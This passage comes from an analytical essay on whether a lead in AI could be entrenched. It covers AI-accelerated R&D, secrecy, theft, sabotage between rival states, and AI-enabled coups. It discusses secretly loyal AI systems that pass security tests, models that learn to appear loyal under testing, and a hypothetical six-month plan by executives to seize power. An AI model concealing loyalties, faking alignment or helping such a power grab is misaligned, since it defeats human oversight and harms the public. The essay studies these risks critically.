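In Sytsma's model, a lead reinforces itself most strongly if AI improves AI. Evidence on whether this is happening comes mainly from inside the companies. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March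 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's calculation that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, as possible reasons for that lower figure.

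METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

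Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. If that was the reason, Anthropic believes it knows valuable things its rivals do not, and published measurements would understate its lead.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labour and computers for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so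 tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour if the computers stay the same. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the removed evidence.

OpenAI's figures seem even more dramatic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

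This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. General indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

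The blog post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the break itself. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computers that had become available in the meantime. A burst like this would end once the company had caught up with what was already possible.

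It is unclear whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up as much. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that the field has sped up less than Anthropic, but both explanations METR offered concern the benchmark scores.

### Whether the gaps are widening

Anthropic's acceleration might have come from adopting a training method that OpenAI already used, which would explain it without AI having done the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed about a year later. OpenAI moved ahead after the first change, and Anthropic caught up after the second. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not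 become four times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this. Progress sped up on three of its four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the paper doesn't settle what happened at Anthropic, where METR saw evidence it could not publish.

A single speed-up gives a limited lead. Suppose two companies are level and one of them doubles its pace. After a year it has made two years' progress at the old rate, and its rival has made one. The leader was at the rival's present level six months ago, so the raw lead is six months. If the rival then doubles its pace too, the lead stays at six months. After a doubling, the lead is half the time the rival takes to match it. To keep widening the gap in months, the leader has to keep speeding up before its rival does.

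The lags in the table have not clearly grown in months, so any widening of the gap in capability has probably come from faster progress across the whole field, which makes a lead of the same length worth more. The lag between the best American companies and the best open-weight models is also a poor measure of the distance between the American companies themselves, which would matter if one of them began to pull away.

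### The criticism that leads do not last

Governments often justify looser AI rules by saying they must stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, argues that this policy wrongly assumes a lead will last. Because AI is software and spreads quickly, the paper argues, a country that gives up safety rules for speed gets a lead of a few months and a lasting increase in danger. Its main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

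Later data support Abiri's view of how long a particular advantage lasts. Chinese and open-weight models have usually matched the leading models of a few months earlier, and OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview well before Anthropic expected. But the gap did not close. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which was then eight months old, and in October 2026 open-weight models were still six to seven months behind in hacking.

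A shrinking gap in test scores can also be misleading. Suppose a leader scores 80%, 92% and 97% on a test at six-month intervals, and a follower gets the same scores six months later. The gap between them falls from 12 percentage points to 5, but the follower is still six months behind.

Abiri also doesn't distinguish between being the only one with a capability and being ahead. Each new capability was exclusive to American companies for only months or, at most, little more than a year, but they stayed ahead of China from 2023 to 2025 because they kept producing new ones. A country could therefore lead throughout the two to five years that Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would take to prepare. But its rival would learn to design each sensor or interceptor a few months later and could start on countermeasures long before the leader had finished building it. Such a lead would be decisive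 only if progress became so fast that the leader could turn an idea into a working weapon within those few months.

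## Secrecy, theft and sabotage

A leader whose ideas reach its rivals within months has an obvious reason to keep them secret. Secrecy can lengthen a lead by slowing the spread of those ideas. It can also delay the response to a lead by hiding it from rival governments and from the holder's own legislature, courts, staff and public.

Secrecy can matter even if it doesn't lengthen the lead, because it can delay a rival's response. Suppose that a leader needs 24 months to build a weapon and its rival needs 18 months to build a defence. If the rival sees the work begin, it can finish its defence six months before the weapon is ready. If the leader hides the work for the first nine months, the rival finishes three months after the weapon is ready, even though its AI is no further behind.

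### Methods, models and the lead itself

A project can hide its methods, its model or the fact that it is ahead. Hiding a method, such as a new way of training, makes the method harder to imitate, and the project can do this while selling access to its model. If it also keeps the model to itself, rivals can't train their own models on the outputs. To hide its lead, the project must keep others from learning how capable its AI is.

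Methods are probably the easiest of these to hide for long, because a method may be a few pages of notes that only a handful of people have read. A large project is harder to hide, since it needs buildings, electricity, chips and staff. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States probably could not get close to superintelligence without China realising, because China could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.

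But those signs reveal a project's size better than its results. A data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains the next model, and developers can improve an algorithm without constructing a new building. So a rival may know that a project is enormous but have little idea how far ahead it is.

### How much time secrecy buys

Gan compared better security with hardware restrictions in the model where a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Halving diffusion, Gan's stand-in for better security, adds 2.9 months. Gan represents hardware restrictions as limits on the follower's own research. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5.

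The comparison that seems to favor secrecy over export controls is between changes of different sizes. Halving diffusion has its full effect at once, while halving the growth of research capacity has no effect at first and leaves the follower with only 29% less capacity after a year than it would otherwise have had. Gan finds no real difference between small cuts of equal size. A 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the lead.

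A small cut in the follower's own research adds as much time as the same cut in diffusion only because Gan assumes a catch-up time of exactly twice the raw lead. The first adds time in proportion to the raw lead, and the second in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. A follower with more computers might catch up in 7.6 months instead of 12. It would rely mostly on its own research rather than on what the leader shares, so a 10% cut in diffusion would add only about five days.

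Secrecy helps a leader more if the leader keeps advancing. In the simple version of the model, if the capability gap is 100 points and the raw lead is six months, halving diffusion would eventually double both. The gap would take a little over ten months to reach 150 points, half of its eventual increase.

Tight security also slows the leader. Researchers can't discuss their work freely, and Katzke and Futerman add that strict surveillance may deter the best of them. In the simple model, though, secrecy still leaves a larger gap than there would be without it, unless it slows the leader by more than about 40%. These results depend on how much diffusion a project can prevent, which nobody has measured.

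### AI that only its maker uses

A company could keep its best model for internal use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warned in 2025 that a company might use such a model to automate its own AI research and gain great power before anyone outside noticed. The company might accept the lost sales if the model's most valuable use was building its successor.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled an AI that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to seize power at home. Amadori and colleagues call this a snap coup. Katzke and Futerman add that a rushed, secret project would escape public control from the start, so an American victory might not preserve the democracy it was supposed to defend.

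It is hard to keep information from rivals without also keeping it from the public, because foreign governments can read whatever a legislature publishes. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other developers, voters and most legislators lost access to it as well. A government could brief a few legislators or judges in private, but they would depend on the project for most of what they knew. Dividing the work so that few employees understand the whole reduces leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who could recognise a misuse of the system and object.

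### The cryptographic findings of 2026

A company can disclose some things and hide others. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

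The two companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They disclosed that the weaknesses exist but did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Other researchers therefore know there is something to find, but everyone also has a reason to change their systems. The companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it relies on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses.

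A project that wanted to read other people's messages would announce nothing, because its advantage would shrink as its targets switched to better cryptography. Hiding its lead would then matter more than hiding its method.

The public heard about the findings well after the government did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency has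 disputed such accounts and denies slowing AI. Whatever the NSA asked for, a few companies and officials were deciding what everyone else should know.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. The paper favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

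The case supports the argument, because two companies found weaknesses independently, though not necessarily the same ones. Secrecy prevents copying, but it can't stop a rival with an equally good model from working on the same problem. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind frontier models, a discovery that any frontier model could make might stay exclusive for only about that long.

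### Stealing and copying the model

A rival that stole the model's parameters would have the leader's AI at once if it had enough chips to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a state could spy on the projects of most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Copying a large model unnoticed is harder than spying on messages. Still, Katzke and Futerman argue that no security is perfect, because employees make mistakes, take bribes, give in to blackmail or act on their beliefs.

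One theft might not end the leader's advantage. If a theft cut the gap in the simple model from 100 points to zero and both projects then continued as before, the leader would be 55 points ahead again after six months. The follower would do better if it could use the stolen AI model to speed up its research, or if it also stole the methods for building the next one.

A rival can distil a model by training its own model on the outputs, without breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around limits on access and collect the outputs of American models. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers distil models to avoid building their own supplies of training data.

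American officials share the concern. The White House's science office published a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to address it. Anthropic wants legislators to state clearly that such copying is illegal and to make it easier for companies to share information about it.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from these measures. Its paper also attributes Chinese developers' progress to their talent, smuggled American chips and access to American chips in foreign data centres, and it does not separate the effect of distillation from the effects of these other advantages. The paper predicts that blocking both chip access and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, but this doesn't show how much either measure would achieve alone. Distillation also requires computing power, so stricter chip controls would probably reduce it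 too.

Keeping the best model off the market would stop most distillation, but it would not prevent theft.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that can't obtain the leader's AI might try to damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already restrains the great powers. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. In their view, a state considering an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, and so should decide against it.

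Their case has four premises:

- A rival's superintelligent AI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it.
- Intelligence agencies can find out about such a project before it succeeds.
- Sabotage is much easier than protection.
- All the governments involved understand this, because a threat deters only those who know about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks that a rival could make on an AI project. After ordinary spying, the rival could turn to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model was disappointing. Training is unpredictable, so the victim might not suspect an attack. If sabotage failed, the rival could openly hack cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

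They think a project can do little to protect itself. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage once it was running.

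If leads are short, limited sabotage would be enough to erase one. For example, delaying the leader by six months would cancel a six-month lead. But the rival would have to repeat the attack whenever the leader pulled ahead again, and the leader could attack the rival's project in return.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt it would work for long. A leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in its own software. Cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them. Better algorithms and chips will also eventually let developers train advanced AI without huge data centres, which would leave rivals with no obvious target.

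Rivals may also fail to see the lead in time. Outsiders struggled to judge Claude Mythos Preview even though some of them could test it, and a rival government might know much less about a secret project. Waiting for certainty would also be risky. A larger lead would make the leader better at defending its own computers and attacking the rival's, so sabotage is most likely to work early, when evidence of the lead is weakest.

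Governments also don't agree on what would justify an attack. AI improves by degrees, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it a moving target. One government might not tolerate a rival automating AI research, while another might object only to a working weapon. If they have never discussed the matter, the leader may unknowingly do something that a rival thinks justifies an attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why the line is hard to predict. Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100. Hacking the leader's project would have a 50% chance of preventing that but would bring a loss of 20, mostly through retaliation. Hacking is then worthwhile if the government thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. The leader can't observe any of these judgments.

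Better security might make an attack less likely but more violent. If it cut the hackers' chance of success to 25%, hacking would be worthwhile only above 80%. If missiles would succeed 80% of the time and cost 60, firing them would be worthwhile above 75%, so the rival would turn to missiles before hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects become very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missiles will be left to deter them.

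Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to make the stand-off safer. States could tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and build data centres far from cities. Inspectors could distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. They might use AI that examines a project's code and reports only whether it follows the rules. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of fortification might convince a rival that a bid for dominance was coming.

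These measures would make the threats clearer, but they require a good deal of cooperation between states that are threatening each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that years of such deterrence might encourage states to train AI to seek power over their adversaries, which could make people more likely to lose control of the AI.

### Preventive war

Katzke and Futerman present a dilemma for any government that wants to race for superintelligence. Its rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it successfully, and may attack it before it is finished if they can't.

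They derive the second danger from the beliefs of people who favour a race. These people expect superintelligence to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If China or Russia expects the same, it has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could not resist effectively.

A rival might limit its attack to a few data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would be betting that the United States would not risk its own cities by retaliating with full force. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players don't face the consequences of a real war.

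A government could avoid the danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence might do, but then they would not be racing, and the government would have little reason to race them. It could also avoid the danger if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would think this only if the race were very close, and then nobody could spare time for safety.

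Besides keeping pace or going to war, a rival can spy on the leader or wait. Espionage might narrow a lead without closing it. A rival that expects to catch up in six months has good reason to wait, unless it thinks the leader will do something irreversible before then. An attack is more tempting if the rival expects the lead to last for years or to grow.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians who have never seen a superintelligent machine may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looked harmless.

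Even so, Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They think war would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

A war could also start by mistake. A country's strength in AI is harder to measure than its stock of aircraft or missiles, so two governments might each think they were the stronger side. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its military computers. Rendall and colleagues are particularly worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of tension between the United States and China. A government that would never bomb a foreign data centre might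 take much greater risks over Taiwan.

### Whether secrecy protects the holder

Complete secrecy would protect the holder from attack, because no one attacks a project without knowing that it is a threat. Partial secrecy could be worse than openness. Rivals that can see an enormous project but can't copy its methods or judge its progress have reason to fear it and no easy way to catch up. They also have to guess which sites are dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that knows its opponent has started to hide its work, wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced AI yet, and considers firing missiles at it.

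Partial secrecy is also the easiest kind for a large project to achieve, since methods are easier to hide than buildings and power lines. The better the project guards its methods, the longer its lead will be and the more its rivals can gain by attacking. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security tends to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

A leader could try to reassure its rivals by revealing what its AI can do and how it uses the AI, while hiding how the AI was made. This would remove some of the guesswork, but it would not help if the truth was frightening. A rival that knew it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a stronger reason to attack than one that only suspected it.

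Whether anyone can stop the holder therefore depends largely on how long its preparations take. A software attack that took a few weeks to prepare might be over before a rival government had noticed the lead, checked the evidence and agreed on a response. The holder's own legislature and courts might also respond too late. But if the holder needed two to five years to build sensors, drones and interceptors, it could hardly hide all the factories, and its rivals would have warning and time to act.

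## What the holder could set in place

The fourth premise requires that the holder of a decisive lead could entrench something. How quickly it could do so depends on what each act needs besides AI. pimpale makes this point about weapons: a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Political acts also need other people's cooperation, such as soldiers obeying orders or foreign governments signing agreements.

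pimpale expects a holder to take the first workable route to domination instead of waiting for a better one, because rivals might catch up in the meantime. Early superintelligent AI would probably also start with technologies that people can already foresee, as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in 1914. If so, a holder in a hurry would rely mostly on familiar things: computers, chips, money and law.

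### How much slower factories are than software

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. It finds that output would double about once a year if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because there would be no workers for new factories, a limit that robots would remove.

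The first few years would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Binder points out that once output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, a six-month head start means 1.4 times the production. While electricity still takes four years to double, a six-month head start provides only 9% more of it. A project whose lead lasts months therefore can't gain much from building factories.

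Binder assumes no new technology, so growth might be much faster. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. At that rate, output would grow 67 million times in six months. But they expect AI to begin by directing human workers, who can refuse or tell others, and machines that copy themselves to come only later. They also discuss whether an authoritarian state without the best AI could still build industry fastest.

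### Keeping rivals behind

A state that controls the suppliers can cut off a rival's chips within days, but the rival keeps the chips it already has. If compute normally doubles every six months and the rival gets no new chips, then after a year it has a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. With the square-root returns Gan assumed, its research would run at half the speed after one year and a quarter after two. An embargo therefore takes about a year to do serious damage, and longer if the rival can make or smuggle chips.

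Energy is harder to withhold, because large countries generate their own electricity. A holder could try to buy up the turbines and transformers that new data centres need, but the manufacturers would have to agree, and everyone else would notice the rising prices.

A holder with nothing but software could attack a rival's research directly by hacking its computers and spoiling its training runs. Suppose the rival lost one month's progress in every three as a result. Leaving copying aside, a raw lead of six months would grow to eight months after half a year and to ten after a full year. The first break-in might take only weeks to prepare, but the holder would then have to keep getting back in without anyone tracing the damage to it.

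### Taking over a state

Coups need many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

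A head of government or a general could replace people with AI that obeys only that leader. An official can resign, leak a document or refuse an illegal order, but a loyal AI system would do none of these. Replacing office staff would need only software and the authority to install it, though the dismissals would be hard to hide. Replacing soldiers would need robots, which on Binder's figures would take years to build in large numbers, so a ruler with only months to act would still depend on human troops.

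Full automation would also weaken citizens in a slower way. Binder observes that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given the public some power over their rulers. Rulers funded by oil revenue can often ignore the public, and automation could put every government in that position.

The head of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to that person, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. A secretly loyal AI that helped build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Planting the loyalty might take a single training run. It would be of little use until armies and ministries relied on the system, which could take years, but the project would need its lead only until it had sold it to them.

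Finally, a few people in a company or a government could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons research. In effect they would have thousands of expert assistants, none of whom would leak the plan to the press. The group could seize power this way within months because it would need neither robots nor customers. Someone would still have to occupy buildings and arrest ministers, so the group would need to win over some officers or deceive them with forged orders.

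All three methods reduce the number of human accomplices, which makes a plot much easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it each month. A plot known to 50 people would then have a 5% chance of staying secret for six months. With ten people the chance is 55%, and with three it is 83%. The 1% is invented, but the effect would be similar for any small risk.

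### Fixing the goals of the next AI systems

Developers shape an AI system's goals mainly in the later stages of training. They write down how the system should behave, collect or generate examples, and reward outputs that fit the description. Existing AI already does some of this work, including grading the outputs, so whoever directs the current system has a strong influence on the next one. The work happens on the project's own computers, and no outsider has to agree to it or even know about it. It takes at least one training run, which may last a few weeks or months.

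The holder's AI might not end up with the goals the holder intended. Training rewards behaviour that the graders can see, so a system could learn to appear loyal during tests without being loyal. The holder also chooses goals only for its own AI. A rival six months behind will give its systems different goals, so the holder's choice will matter to the world only if its AI comes into wide use or does something drastic before the rival catches up.

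*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on more than getting AI's goals right, contrary to a common view. Even if AI did exactly what its makers wanted, people would still have to decide who controls it, what rights digital beings should have and who owns resources in space. A holder could decide some of these questions in advance through training, for example by making its AI refuse to help anyone who challenged the holder's authority.

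### Claiming property and space

On Earth, the holder could buy land, mines and companies as fast as it found money and willing sellers, if courts recognised the purchases. Resources in space have no owner, so the holder could take them without finding a seller, which is why Davidson thought space could make a temporary lead permanent.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could begin to settle every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached the Milky Way, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any. In their plan, people surround the sun with a swarm of solar collectors and use the energy to launch probes. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself from material it finds on arrival.

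The six hours in the title is only the time needed to collect energy for the launch. In that case, people send about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, two to each of 762 million galaxies, at 80% of the speed of light. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down, and the self-copying machine inside weighs 30 grams. The launch takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, of which the collectors capture a third, and the launchers turn half of that into motion:

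1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

Building the collectors takes much longer. Armstrong and Sandberg propose to make them out of the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels power machines that dig up material and throw it into space, factories turn the material into collectors, and the collectors beam back power for more digging. The calculation assumes that:

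- the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half of the planet is suitable for making collectors;
- each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit.

Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four. The five-year processing delay accounts for much of that time. If processing took one year, the same feedback loop would finish in roughly eight or nine years.

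Both figures leave out the time needed to invent the machines and get them to Mercury. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit there. The launch time depends heavily on the machine weighing only 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like a design from 1980, the fusion launch would need 11,400 years' worth of energy instead of six hours' worth.

A probe launched later could also arrive first if it were faster. If one probe left at 80% of the speed of light and another followed a year later at 99%, the second would overtake the first after about four light years, just short of the nearest star. A holder would therefore have to be sure that no one would soon build anything faster.

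If the lead lasted only months, the holder could claim property in space on paper but do no more. A legislature could declare rights over the Moon or the asteroids within weeks, but other countries could ignore them until someone was there to enforce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work on space property law now, because there may be no time for long deliberation once progress speeds up.

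### Writing treaties, standards and constitutions

A holder could offer other countries a treaty while they were in no position to bargain. AI could draft it in minutes, but governments would take much longer to accept it. Fifty countries settled the text of the United Nations Charter in two months in 1945, working from a draft by the great powers, and it came into force four months later. American occupation officials wrote the first draft of Japan's post-war constitution in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament then debated and amended it. It took effect in May 1947, 15 months after the first draft, even though Japan was defeated and occupied.

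*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would form within eight months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. But people would still think at their usual speed, as if they had lived through the original century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban negotiations, believed that the American government would have chosen a far riskier course if it had needed to decide within a day.

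A holder could exploit this by setting short deadlines. Some governments would sign terms they barely understood. Others might panic and threaten war, and governments with nuclear weapons could refuse.

Fair agreements are easier to reach before anyone has a lead. Two projects with equal chances of winning might each prefer a guaranteed half share of power to a coin toss for all of it. Once one has a 90% chance, it has little reason to settle for half. This fits the paper's warning that agreements to share power will work only if people make them before the intelligence explosion.

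Technical standards need less formal consent. If a company releases the first good system for AI agents to identify themselves and pay one another, other companies may build on it simply because it is available. That could happen within months, though users could still leave if switching were easy.

### A company with six months

Suppose a company has AI that can do any remote job as well as the best human experts, and its nearest rival will reach that level in six months. A few executives want to make the company's power permanent. The company has no army, and all its staff and data centres are in one country.

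| Month | What the executives do | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrict the model to themselves and about ten staff, and use it to speed up research and tighten security | The researchers who built the model know what it can do, and one of them tells an official. The model refuses to help. |
| 2 | Start training a successor that is secretly loyal to them, and prepare to hack the rival | Safety testers find the loyalty, or the training doesn't produce it. |
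| 3 | Begin spoiling the rival's training runs, and offer the successor cheaply to ministries, banks and military contractors | The rival traces the attack. Buyers want months of tests and a second supplier. |
| 4 | Spend the income on lobbying for a law that makes the company the government's only AI supplier | Competitors and legislators object, or the legislature is in recess. |
| 5 | Either carry on quietly or attempt a coup with hacked communications and forged orders | Commanders check the orders in person. Police cut the power to the data centres. |
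| 6 | Use whatever they have gained before the rival arrives | The rival reaches the model's original level on time. |

If sabotage slowed the rival's progress by a third from the start of month 3, the rival would arrive at the end of month 8 instead of month 6. The company would also have kept improving its own AI, so its lead might be larger than when it started.

The coup in month 5 is the weakest step. Hacking might confuse a government for a few days, but it would not give the executives anyone to hold the capital. Unless some officers had joined them, they would probably lose everything, including the company. A cautious group would carry on quietly. After six months it might have a successor with goals it chose, some government contracts and a great deal of money. It would not have a robot army, and few important institutions would yet depend on its secretly loyal AI.

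### Whether a government would step in

Sceptics reply that a government would seize or stop such a company long before month 5, and events in 2026 give them some support. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, and describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

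The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its promises. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

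The US government has become more willing to control companies in general. It now owns stakes in 40 of them, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control. Some commentators want the government to go further, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

So the executives in the example could not expect months of freedom once officials understood what the executives had. But the government acted against Anthropic after the company had released a model, and officials were worried about a possible way around its safeguards. A model used only inside the company would attract less attention. The order also restricted who could use the models but did not take them away from Anthropic. To stop a company from secretly using its own AI, a government would need inspectors inside the company who could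 recognise what they saw. Settling terms with Anthropic took 18 days, and a hostile company might have carried out its first sabotage in that time.

Seizing the company would also transfer its lead to whoever gave the order, perhaps a president or the head of an intelligence agency, who would then have exclusive access to the best AI as well as soldiers and police. The sceptics' reply is a good reason to doubt that a company could take over a state by itself, but it is much less reassuring about a head of government who already commands the army and wants to stay in office.

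### Minimum times

The times in this table are estimates based on judgment and on the assumption that AI matches the best human experts at remote work. Each covers the period from the start of preparations until the act first has a real effect.

| Act | What it needs besides AI | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals' research | A way into their computers | 2 to 8 weeks, then repeated attacks |
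| Fix the goals of the holder's next AI | Its own computers and a few discreet staff | 1 to 3 months |
| Cut off rivals' chips | A government with power over the suppliers | Days to order, about a year to halve research speed |
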